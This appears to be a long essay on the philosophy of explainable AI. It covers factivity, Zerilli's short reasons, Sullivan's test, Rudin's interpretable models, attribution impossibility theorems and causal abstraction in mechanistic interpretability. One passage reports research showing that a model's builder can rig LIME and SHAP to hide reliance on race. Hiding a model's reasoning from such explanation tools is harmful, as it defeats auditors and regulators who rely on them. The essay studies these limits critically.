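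Factivists, who hold that understanding requires truth, have a good reply in Insa Lawler's argument, reported by Beisbart and Räz, that falsehoods can help a person reach understanding without being part of what she understands. Jonathan Kvanvig points out that someone who uses a false model need not believe anything false, provided she knows how the model is wrong. A student who learns the gas law properly comes to believe, correctly, that thin gases behave almost as if their particles never interacted, without believing that they never do.

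Nawar (2021) divides the view that Elgin attacks into two theses: that the thing of fundamental value in inquiry is a state such as knowledge or true belief, and that truth is the aim of belief. The student's case seems to refute neither. Elgin (2021) resists ending the dispute by counting approximations as a kind of truth, arguing that literal truth has attractive features of its own that a broader notion would blur.

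For explanations of AI, the two camps differ less than they seem to. On both views, and on bounded factivity, a doctor should not believe that the network really is a weighted sum. The difference matters most when nobody can say how far an explanation holds. A user who doesn't know the range of LIME's weighted sum has no true sentence like the student's about thin gases, so on a factivist view it is hard to see what she has understood.

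Beisbart and Räz suggest a compromise in which explanations have to be true but understanding does not. By that standard, nobody can yet explain how most deep networks work, though people may understand them moderately well through simplified models. They admit that the compromise fails if understanding something is basically knowing its explanation, as the philosopher Kareem Khalifa holds.

### Reasons short enough to use

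Someone whom a court's software has rated as dangerous wants to know whether the decision was justified. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that an incomplete explanation is often enough for this, if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do.

Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. The council could explain its decision by stating the two or three considerations that moved the majority, such as a wish to protect nearby recreation areas. Residents could argue with those reasons, which makes them much more useful than scans of the members' brains taken during the debate. Since people accept explanations of this kind from human officials, whose brains are at least as complicated as any neural network, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more when a machine does the official's job.

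A brief explanation is worthless if the stated reasons had nothing to do with the decision, so he also asks that explanations support prediction. If the reasons did affect the decision, an observer should be able to use them to predict what the system would do in other cases, including new ones. A short list of reasons is sometimes enough. One risk assessment tool used by American law enforcement agencies draws on 137 variables, yet researchers could predict its scores from a person's age and number of previous convictions. If an explanation revealed that a tool had raised someone's score because of her Hispanic heritage, she could challenge the decision without knowing anything else about the software.

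Zerilli requires explanations to be only as accurate as those people give for their own decisions, but he concedes that this accuracy may be impossible to measure, which makes the benchmark hard to apply. One of his own examples raises a further difficulty. Suppose a tool uses criminal history and age, both correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. An explanation that cites race may predict the scores well, and Zerilli calls it valuable for that reason, though also somewhat misleading. It is more than somewhat misleading for anyone who asks what would happen if the person's race were different and her record and age the same, because it implies that the score would change when it would not. Predicting outputs for typical cases is easier than predicting the effect of a change.

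He also accepts that some situations call for more than a simplified explanation. If many factors contribute about equally, a list short enough to read will not predict well. Engineers need details to repair a malfunction. An explanation can also report a correlation correctly and still leave a reviewer unable to judge it. A medical system once associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia because doctors treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively, not because asthma protects the lungs. In that case, someone knew enough medicine to explain the correlation. When nobody does, a clear statement of the system's reasons will not show whether they are good, and anyone using a model to learn about the world can expect to run into such cases.

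### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Fleisher and Elgin both need a way to tell a helpful falsehood from a harmful one. Emily Sullivan, whose earlier work on link uncertainty Oh relies on, proposes one in *SIDEs* (2024). She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Both the gas law and the model contained a convenient falsehood, but the model's falsehood affected what people wanted to know, because it shifted blame from motorways to farms. The institute later removed this simplification.

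The test starts with the explanation's purpose. A researcher then has to say what kind of idealisation the method uses and why that kind suits the purpose, turn its ideals into a rule that an explanation can pass or fail, and check that the explanation does not mislead its audience about its limits. Failure at any stage, or a mismatch between stages, counts against the explanation. A method can pass the mathematical part and still fail with its audience. An explanation can be "deceptive" in this sense even if nobody meant to deceive. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) likewise separates deliberate deception from deception that arises from technical limits and users' biases.

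For the kind of idealisation, Sullivan borrows a theory from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a good explanation isolates the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. She considers three rules that could put this into practice. Write b for the black-box model and e for the explanation:

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x. The explanation has to reproduce all the model's outputs.
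- Elimination: if the explanation classes some features as irrelevant, taking them away from the model's input must leave its decision unchanged.
- Probability: one of the other rules must hold with at least some stated probability.

Map does not check the reasons for an output, so an explanation could pass it and still be wrong about what mattered. Elimination checks the reasons, but someone has to run it separately for each decision. The probability rule may suit an engineer looking for faults, but a person refused a loan wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

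Sullivan concludes that the leading attribution methods are at serious risk of failing. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black-box model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. This is a harsh way to judge LIME, which is supposed to describe a network only near one input. Elimination would be a fairer test, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied it. She inferred that the methods would not pass it reliably because they are easy to manipulate. Her verdict also assumes that Strevens's theory is the right standard. Unlike Strevens's theory, Fleisher's account allows an explanation to suppress factors that make a difference if doing so brings out a pattern someone cares about.

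The part of the test about purpose is more secure. People sometimes use counterfactual explanations to learn why a model refused a loan, and sometimes to learn what the applicant can do about it. If the main reason was the applicant's age, "pay off your credit card" may be sound advice but a false account of the decision. The account only has to be right about the model, while the advice also has to be right about the world, since paying off one debt may affect her savings. Sullivan would accept an explanation that leaves out the main reason if it is clearly labelled as advice.

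If no single method passes, she suggests using several together, as chemists use two theories of bonding whose assumptions conflict. Someone would then have to decide how to combine conflicting explanations, and too many explanations can overload the people they are meant for.

### What a summary loses

Information theory has an exact way to describe the trade between brevity and accuracy. Let X be the thing to describe, such as a model's output for a randomly chosen patient, and let X̂ be what a person can reconstruct from a shortened description. A distortion function d(x, x̂) sets the penalty for believing x̂ when the truth is x. The mutual information I(X; X̂) measures, in bits, how much X̂ reveals about X. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function is then

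R(D) = min I(X; X̂), taken over all ways of producing X̂ from X that keep the average of d(X, X̂) at or below D

In words, R(D) is the least information needed to keep the average error below a set level.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a disease from two factors, A and B, and the four combinations are equally common. One explanation of the model is an additive summary, in which each factor contributes a fixed amount, as in LIME's weighted sum. The best such summary starts at −0.025 and adds 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B. Another explanation is the rule that the risk is 0.90 with both factors and 0.20 otherwise.

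| | Model | Additive summary | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.20 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.20 |
| Both factors | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.90 |
| Change from removing A when both are present | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.70 |
| Change from adding A when neither is present | +0.20 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Average change from adding A | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.35 |

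If the penalty is the squared error, it averages 0.0156 for the summary and 0.005 for the rule. The rule also needs less information. The summary gives each of the four combinations its own number, so it takes 2 bits to convey which number applies to a patient. The rule only separates patients with both factors from everyone else, which takes about 0.81 bits on average, so R(0.005) is at most 0.81. On Shannon's terms, there seems to be no reason to prefer the summary.

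But people ask a model particular questions. If a patient with both factors asks how much her predicted risk would fall without A, the rule is exactly right and the summary is off by 0.25. If a patient with neither factor asks whether A would raise her predicted risk, the rule wrongly implies that it would not. The summary correctly implies an increase, though it more than doubles the true change of 0.20. If a health official asks for the average effect of A on the model's predictions, the summary is exactly right and the rule is too low.

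The harm done by a loss therefore depends on the question asked. In Shannon's function, the question determines the choice of d, which someone has to make before calculating anything, and squared error on the outputs is only one option. This matters for the measure of bounded factivity that Oh leaves to future work, because no single score for the distance between an explanation and a model could settle whether the explanation is safe to use. The same distance can be harmless for one question and serious for another. The example also shows the weakness of Sullivan's map rule. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, the summary and the rule both reproduce all of the model's decisions, but they imply different effects of removing A.

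Researchers have used related mathematics to study networks themselves. Beisbart and Räz mention work by Naftali Tishby and others, who try to explain why networks do well on new data in terms of a trade-off between predicting accurately and compressing the input. That work concerns what a network retains of its data, so studying how much a person retains of an explanation requires a separate account of how compression relates to human understanding.

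### Kepler and the stenographer

Many computer scientists think understanding and compression are very closely related. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld built a theory on a similar idea in 2018. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), Wilkenfeld holds that a person understands something to the extent that she can generate useful information about it from a shorter description.

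Queloz and Beckmann think this is nearly right. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. An ingenious stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but only Kepler's version advanced our understanding of the heavens. The stenographer would have used a real pattern, since certain terms recur in the records. That pattern might help with other texts in the same notation, but not with predicting where Venus will be next month.

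Queloz and Beckmann deny that compression is understanding. People can compress the same data by grasping very different structures, so we can't tell which structure someone has grasped just from the fact that they compressed it. On their account, a person understands a subject when she has a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. She doesn't need to store separately what the model lets her predict. Compression therefore results from understanding, and they call it understanding's "representational shadow".

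They put the trade-off in terms of description length. Let L(M) be the number of bits needed to state a model M, and L(D|M) the number needed to state the data D once M is known. A good model makes the data unsurprising, so L(D|M) is small. Someone trying to understand a subject looks for the M that minimises

L(D|M) + λL(M)

where λ sets how much accuracy she will give up for simplicity. Ideally D would be future data, but she has to make do with the past, and a preference for simple models helps to keep her from mistaking accidents in the record for real patterns. Shannon's rate counts what someone has to say about each case, whereas L(M) counts what it takes to state the explanation itself.

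A small L(M) can make explanations harder to follow. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" from a single connective, ↑, meaning "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements soon become unreadable.

Limits on memory explain why people need fairly simple models, but Queloz and Beckmann think social life explains why people prize something as compact as three laws that fit on a page. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from, and they rarely have time to watch someone work through hundreds of cases. So they ask her to explain the principle, or to say what would happen if something were different. She earns trust if she can show her understanding in a short conversation, and she can teach it if she can state it in a few principles. Over time, these demands push people towards compact and general principles. Queloz and Beckmann argue for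 this as a hypothesis about why people have the concept of understanding, but they do not test it by experiment. They allow that some understanding stays tacit, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a position.

This helps explain why Beisbart and Räz's dilemma arises. Training rewards a network for accuracy but doesn't require it to justify itself in conversation or teach a student. Queloz and Beckmann say that rewarding accuracy alone leads to "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. A post-hoc explanation compresses this understanding for an audience that needs something it can discuss and pass on.

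However, the audience's needs don't show how simple the network or the world is. The additive summary and the rule are both easy to teach, but neither answers every question correctly. An explanation can also compress the wrong thing, as the stenographer did. A short, faithful explanation of how Deep Patient seems to track doctors' test orders would be easy to teach, but it would describe how hospitals keep records more than how diseases develop.

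## The case against explaining a model after the fact

Oh's standard requires users to know where an explanation is wrong, but critics of post-hoc explanation think they usually don't. The best-known case against the practice is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

Rudin argues that any explanation short of a duplicate of the model must disagree with it somewhere. Suppose an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases. Someone facing a single decision can't tell whether hers is among the other 10%, so she can't trust the explanation, and Rudin concludes that she can't trust the black box either. That last step is too quick, because a good track record might be a reason to trust a model that nobody can explain. But the rest of the argument is hard to reject for anyone who has only one case and no way to check it.

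Agreement on outputs isn't enough either, and Rudin gives a real case like Zerilli's example of an explanation that cites race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica took the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and fitted a linear model to them with race as an input. ProPublica then alleged that COMPAS depended on race even after age and criminal history were taken into account. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and that it may depend on race only through race's correlation with those two factors.

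### A model that people can read

Rudin's remedy is to constrain the form of a model from the start, so that people can read it directly. Her main example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
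- someone of any age with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 items of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Zerilli treated the predictability of such a tool's scores as a sign that a short explanation can be enough. Rudin would replace the tool with the short list. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs as well, or at least one requiring sellers to report how well readable models perform.

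COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks, though. Rudin herself says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The obstacle is secrecy, which Oh's account sets aside, rather than the complexity of deep networks.

Oh answers that people accept readable models although they capture the world imperfectly, and he sees no difference in principle between that and accepting an explanation that captures a network imperfectly. This is a fair point, but someone who explains a network takes on both the network's errors about the world and the explanation's errors about the network. In Oh's chain, f ← h* ← p*, a readable model takes the place of h*, and no explanation p* is needed. The extra step of explaining is worth taking only if the network is considerably more accurate than any readable model.

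A good enough explanation can make the network unnecessary. If a network is right in 90% of cases, and a simple explanation gives the same output as the network in 95%, then the explanation is right in at least 85%. A court might well prefer to use the explanation instead of the network. An explanation that holds only near one input can't replace the network in this way, and neither can a heat map, which makes no predictions.

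### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and the most accurate predictors were simple ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model performed as well as the black boxes and won one of the prizes.

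Rudin (2025) gives a theoretical reason in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The "Rashomon effect" is the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues that noise produces this effect. When outcomes are partly random, complex models tend to fit accidents in the data and do worse on new cases, so the analyst has to choose among simpler ones. Many models then perform about equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple enough to read.

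The argument doesn't apply in the same way when the input determines the answer, as it does when a model identifies a chair in a photograph. The retinal photographs seem to be such a case, since a given person's recorded sex isn't random. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language, but she still pursues readable vision models. Her group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and reports accuracy close to that of the original networks.

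Recent evidence supports a weaker claim than "no trade-off". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The best methods for predicting quantities were explainable boosting machines, which add up one learned curve per input and sometimes a few for pairs of inputs, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. No method was consistently ahead on yes-or-no questions. The study included no black boxes, but it cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) agrees that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, but notes that they lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together.

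Direct comparisons show mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a network designed to be readable, which matched or beat an ordinary neural network on six of seven datasets. It scored lower than XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on six of the seven. Most of those gaps were small, but on one dataset the network scored 0.878 and XGBoost scored 0.942, where 1 is perfect.

Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard for data in tables, with ratings of the kind used in chess. On the similar leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*, a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 10 datasets for every loss. These are the ratings on 98 classification datasets, with the board's measure of how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset:

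| Method | Rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,405 | 9.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned boosted trees | 1,143 | 21.6% |
| Best linear model | 949 | 31.0% |

The linear model's last place does little to weaken Rudin's position, because she already considers linear models too simple. For instance, they can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, while an additive model can. She recommends additive models and optimised decision trees, and the board contains neither. The gap between the top two rows is harder to reconcile with her 2025 claim that sophisticated methods all perform about the same on noisy problems. However, the scores are averages over all the datasets, not just the noisy ones. *TabAbax* warns that its own model may do less well on noisy data with a weak signal, because its training excluded such cases.

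So anyone with noisy tabular data should try a readable model first, and many people who use a neural network probably don't need one. The case for readable models is much weaker for photographs and scans, where a scientist who insists on one may first have to find out what to measure, as Yamashita and colleagues did with their 42 measurements of the retina.

Rudin is clear that a readable model doesn't settle questions about the world either. If many models fit equally well, two statisticians can each find a good one and draw opposite conclusions about causes. She recommends looking for causes without relying on any single model, for example by comparing people who are almost identical except for the factor in question. She and Oh agree more about phenomenon understanding than the titles of their papers suggest, because both think that evidence about the world has to come from somewhere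 other than the model's form.

### False hope and insincere reasons

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam wrote about the "false hope" of current explainable AI in medicine. According to Oh, they argue that post-hoc explanations seem to provide understanding without a reliable basis for it, and that people draw overconfident conclusions from them. An eye doctor who already suspects that the shape of the optic disc matters may take a heat map highlighting the disc as confirmation, though the map can't show whether the model used shape or colour.

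Oh replies that human experts also suffer from confirmation bias, and nobody proposes to ignore them. He wants to manage the bias in explanations with the methods science already uses. This is a good answer for a laboratory, where someone will go on to measure the discs, but a poor one for a clinic, where the doctor has to act on the explanation the same day.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the philosopher Boris Babic and the law professor Glenn Cohen object to the use of such explanations in law and call the methods "insincere-by-design". A Canadian bill of 2022 would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated decision about them. Babic and Cohen argue that post-hoc methods often can't supply these. The explanations aren't unique, often don't give the actual reasons, and are produced only after the decision. They are therefore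 a bad guide to what a person should do next and a bad basis for blame. Unlike Rudin, Babic and Cohen accept that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate. They think it is better to accept that loss of accuracy openly than to rely on the "fool's gold" of post-hoc explanations.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to these critics in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. Like Zerilli, they appeal to the imperfect explanations that people already accept from human experts. Explanations can also help a doctor predict how a system's output would change with different inputs, and in one trial heat maps made radiologists more accurate at finding lung lesions. A good justification also doesn't have to be the real reason for a decision. A manager may cite a lack of money when turning down a project out of worry about their own job, and the lack of money is still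 a good justification.

But Hatherley and colleagues recognise the problem with their own example. If the money turned up, the manager would still say no, so anyone who had gone looking for funds would have wasted her time. This is what Babic and Cohen mean when they say that insincere explanations don't guide action. Hatherley and colleagues show that post-hoc explanations can be useful to doctors, but don't claim that such explanations solve the whole black-box problem. The explanations they defend provide mostly functional understanding, which Páez considers well short of the goal.

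### A theorem about attribution

A mathematical result makes part of the critics' case precise. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that compare a model's output for one input, x, with its outputs for a set of other inputs called the baseline. SHAP typically uses the training data as its baseline. Another popular method, Integrated Gradients, often uses a single blank input, such as a black image. Both methods have two properties:

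- Completeness: the features' scores add up to h*(x) minus the average of h* over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

These sound like sensible requirements, but they cause trouble even with one feature. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from one blood measurement, and her value is 5. The baseline consists of two other patients, with values of 1 and 9. Completeness then fixes the score: it has to be the output at 5 minus the average of the outputs at 1 and 9. Here are three possible models:

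| Blood measurement | Rising model | Falling model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 (the patient) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 9 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

A doctor who reads +0.2 as "a slightly higher value would raise her predicted risk" is right about one model and wrong about the other two. The scores can also change when the models' behavior near the patient stays the same. If the outputs at 1 and 9 were 0.6 and 0.8, every score would be −0.2.

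The theorem extends this to any number of features. Take two ways a model might behave near x, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution alone. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of being right when the model behaves in the first way, and the sensitivity its chance when the model behaves in the second, in each case for the least favourable model. Then

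specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin toss does as well as that. The proof builds pairs of models like the ones in the table, which differ in exactly the respect that the user cares about and get the same score.

This requires two assumptions. The first is that there is room to vary the feature around x, with part of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and the attributions are correct for them.

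The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked how well explanation methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near x, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they don't show that a map marking a whole region, such as the optic disc, is useless.

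People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit, though a score of zero doesn't imply that.

### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest an alternative. A user who can say exactly what she wants to know about a model can often find out by running it many times. Suppose she worries that a network relies on a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray, and wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are guaranteed to catch more than 90% of such cases and never raise a false alarm. The method is crude, and the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the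 number of features.

Oh takes this as support for his view because it favours methods fitted to a task over general-purpose ones. It supports choosing the question first, as Laura did when she asked about pupils' grades, but not the general-purpose attributions that many scientists use. The guaranteed answer is also about h*, not f. An attribution method that is no better than guessing may still lead someone to a true hypothesis, but so could choosing features at random.

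Even a correct attribution describes only one model. Two blood markers for a disease might rise and fall together, so that one good model relies mostly on the first and an equally good model relies mostly on the second. A single ranking of the markers, meant to hold for whichever model training produces, must be wrong about one of the models unless it leaves the two markers unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof of a general version of this, checked by computer in the proof language Lean. A researcher studying the disease may therefore see one marker ranked above the other only by an accident of training.

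### Missed cues and hard computations

Users often want explanations to catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which marked images from a particular type of machine. She says that a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed this. She may concede too much to defenders of post-hoc explanations. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that such explanations may fail to reveal a spurious cue when the user doesn't already know about it. An earlier study, which Hatherley and colleagues mention, found that some methods give reassuring explanations even of untrained networks.

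Attributions can also be deliberately misleading. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's builder can make LIME and SHAP hide the model's reliance on a feature such as race. This matters more for a regulator inspecting a company's model than for scientists studying their own, who have no reason to rig the attributions.

Better methods would help with some of these failures, but they have limits. Oh reports that Shahaf Bassan and colleagues (2024) and Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025) proved that many tasks of finding a concise and faithful explanation are NP-hard or worse. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For example, finding the smallest set of Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements that is enough to determine a network's output means choosing from about 4.4 trillion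 sets, and in the worst case there may be no way to do it without searching a large share of them. Adolfi and colleagues' results cover the search for small circuits inside a network, so examining the model's internals doesn't remove the difficulty.

These results rule out a general guarantee, but success is still possible in particular cases. Rudin makes the same point about her own approach, since finding the best short list of rules is also hard in the worst case. But CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

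### Foundations before methods

Some explainability researchers now think their field has too many methods and too little idea of what they are for. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues for work on definitions and evaluations rather than more methods. In a blog post, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, co-author Suraj Srinivas (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used a language model to survey explainability papers at three leading conferences. Most of the papers proposed new methods, and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions. The team also surveyed researchers in universities and industry, who were somewhat optimistic about the tools but had no way of measuring the benefit.

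The position paper considers the objection that methods have usually come before theory in machine learning, but argues that more ad hoc methods are likely to add to the confusion in explainability. Srinivas compares explainability with computer vision, where everyone agreed that better scores on the ImageNet image-recognition challenge meant progress. Explainability has no such test, and he doubts anyone can say whether it has made meaningful progress.

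This criticism applies to Oh as much as to the makers of heat maps. He requires that someone has validated an explanation method for its task, but without an agreed definition of a good explanation, it is unclear what the validation should measure. Klein and colleagues could avoid the question because they later measured the tissue itself. A patient or defendant who receives an explanation usually has no comparable way to check it.

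## Explanations read from inside the network

The attribution scores that Bilodeau and colleagues tested describe how a network's output relates to its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think it is better to look inside a trained network, and they try to find and write down the procedure it follows. If the network contains such a procedure, an explanation could describe it instead of substituting for it, and the case against post-hoc explanation would be much weaker.

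In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They start from the fact that networks generalise. A network that does well on new photographs must have picked up some regularity in its training photographs, whereas a network trained on randomised data can only memorise. A regularity, like the one Kepler found in Brahe's records, allows a shorter description of the data. So training must leave some structure in the network, and the network's computations with that structure explain its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an ideal account of those computations the network's "ur-explanation".

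They contrast this with a view they find in Andrews, that a machine learning model simply infers new cases from old ones. Someone who sees a model only in that way can trust it as people trust an oracle, because it has been right before, whereas the ur-explanation lets a person look at the reasons.

The argument shows that a network which generalises has captured something, but not that what it captured comes in steps a person could state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks have memorised answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that people can understand most of what matters in a network, and they treat their field as depending on this conjecture. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which nobody could put into terms that people understand.

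### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions. A mechanistic explanation has to be

- model-level: it explains the network itself and not the larger software system around it, which may include search tools or several networks;
- ontic: it refers to things that are really in the network;
- causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from input to output, step by step, without gaps;
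- falsifiable: it could turn out to be wrong.

The second condition sets this view apart from Fleisher's and Elgin's. Fleisher thinks LIME's weighted sum can give people understanding even though it isn't anywhere in the network. A mechanistic explanation fails if it mentions a part the network doesn't have, however helpful the explanation may be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether part of a network represents something. Suppose a pattern of activations (the numbers a network computes at some layer) is said to represent the shape of the optic disc. First, it should be possible to work out the disc's shape from the activations. Second, the network should do worse at its task if that information is removed. Third, it should be possible to make the network get the shape wrong, for example by copying in the activations from a photograph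 with an oval disc so that the network treats a round disc as oval. A heat map that lights up over the disc does not show that the activations pass any of these tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define explanatory faithfulness. Let xᵢ be the activations at layer i of the network, and sᵢ the activations that the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is faithful over a dataset to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer. This is more demanding than behavioural faithfulness, which, like Sullivan's map rule, requires only that the outputs match.

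Rudin's complaint also applies here, since the account that best matches the network is a copy of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply, much as Elgin would, that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. I think they are right, but this makes explanations less independent of people's purposes than the word "ontic" seemed to imply.

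Someone still decides what to leave out, as in Oh's account, and the explanation is true only at the level of detail that person chose.

### A network that adds

Causal abstraction is a way to test a short account of a long computation by checking whether a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions inside a complex one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at 1 regardless of the others.

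Let L be the network and H the simple model. Two translations connect them: τ turns states of L into states of H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

A researcher gets the same result whether she intervenes in the network and translates the outcome into the simple model's terms, or translates the intervention into those terms and runs the simple model with it.

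Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed causal model first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The outputs alone can't confirm this, because computing a + (b + c) would give the same total. The researcher picks a group of units that she believes hold S. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), then on (4, 5, 6), where S should be 9. She copies the state of those units from the second run into the first and lets the network finish. The causal model predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

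If the network does output 12, she has learned surprisingly little. Had the units held b + c, the swap would have inserted 11, and the network would have output 1 + 11, which is also 12. The three possible pairings agree here because each number in the second run is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. Another choice of second run separates them:

| What the units hold | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
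|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| a + c | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 13 = 15 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the share of outputs that the causal model predicted correctly. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9 and the units hold b + c, the correct model will be right in every swap, while the model with S = a + b will be right in only 6.7% of them.

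Real scores usually fall somewhere in between, and the average doesn't show where the failures are. A network might score 90% because it forms a + b except when the sum needs a carry. Rudin's objection about users who have only a single case applies here too. But a swap, unlike an attribution score, tests what a particular part of the network does to the rest.

The parts can be groups of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a small logic circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, and B₂ records whether the last two match. The output records whether B₁ and B₂ match. They give a network of 13 units that implements the circuit. Two of its units together stand for B₁, which counts as 1 when their values are equal, and four units correspond to nothing in the circuit. The circuit is still an abstraction of the network, because it omits those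 details but its results match the network's under every permitted intervention.

### When the translation does the work

The explanation depends on which translations a researcher may use. In the logic circuit, the translation only checks whether two numbers are equal. A more powerful translation could itself do the computation attributed to the network.

If every input to the addition network leaves a different state in its units, a flexible enough translation can read the whole state, recover a, b and c, and add a and b itself. To insert S = 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3), the translation installs the state that the network would have had on (4, 5, 3). The network then outputs 12, regardless of the order in which it adds the numbers. The causal model would therefore get a perfect score on every swap, as would its rivals.

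Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, some translation will match any neural network to any algorithm. They also looked at the task of completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Language models with random settings couldn't do this task, but the researchers still found translations for them that scored 100%.

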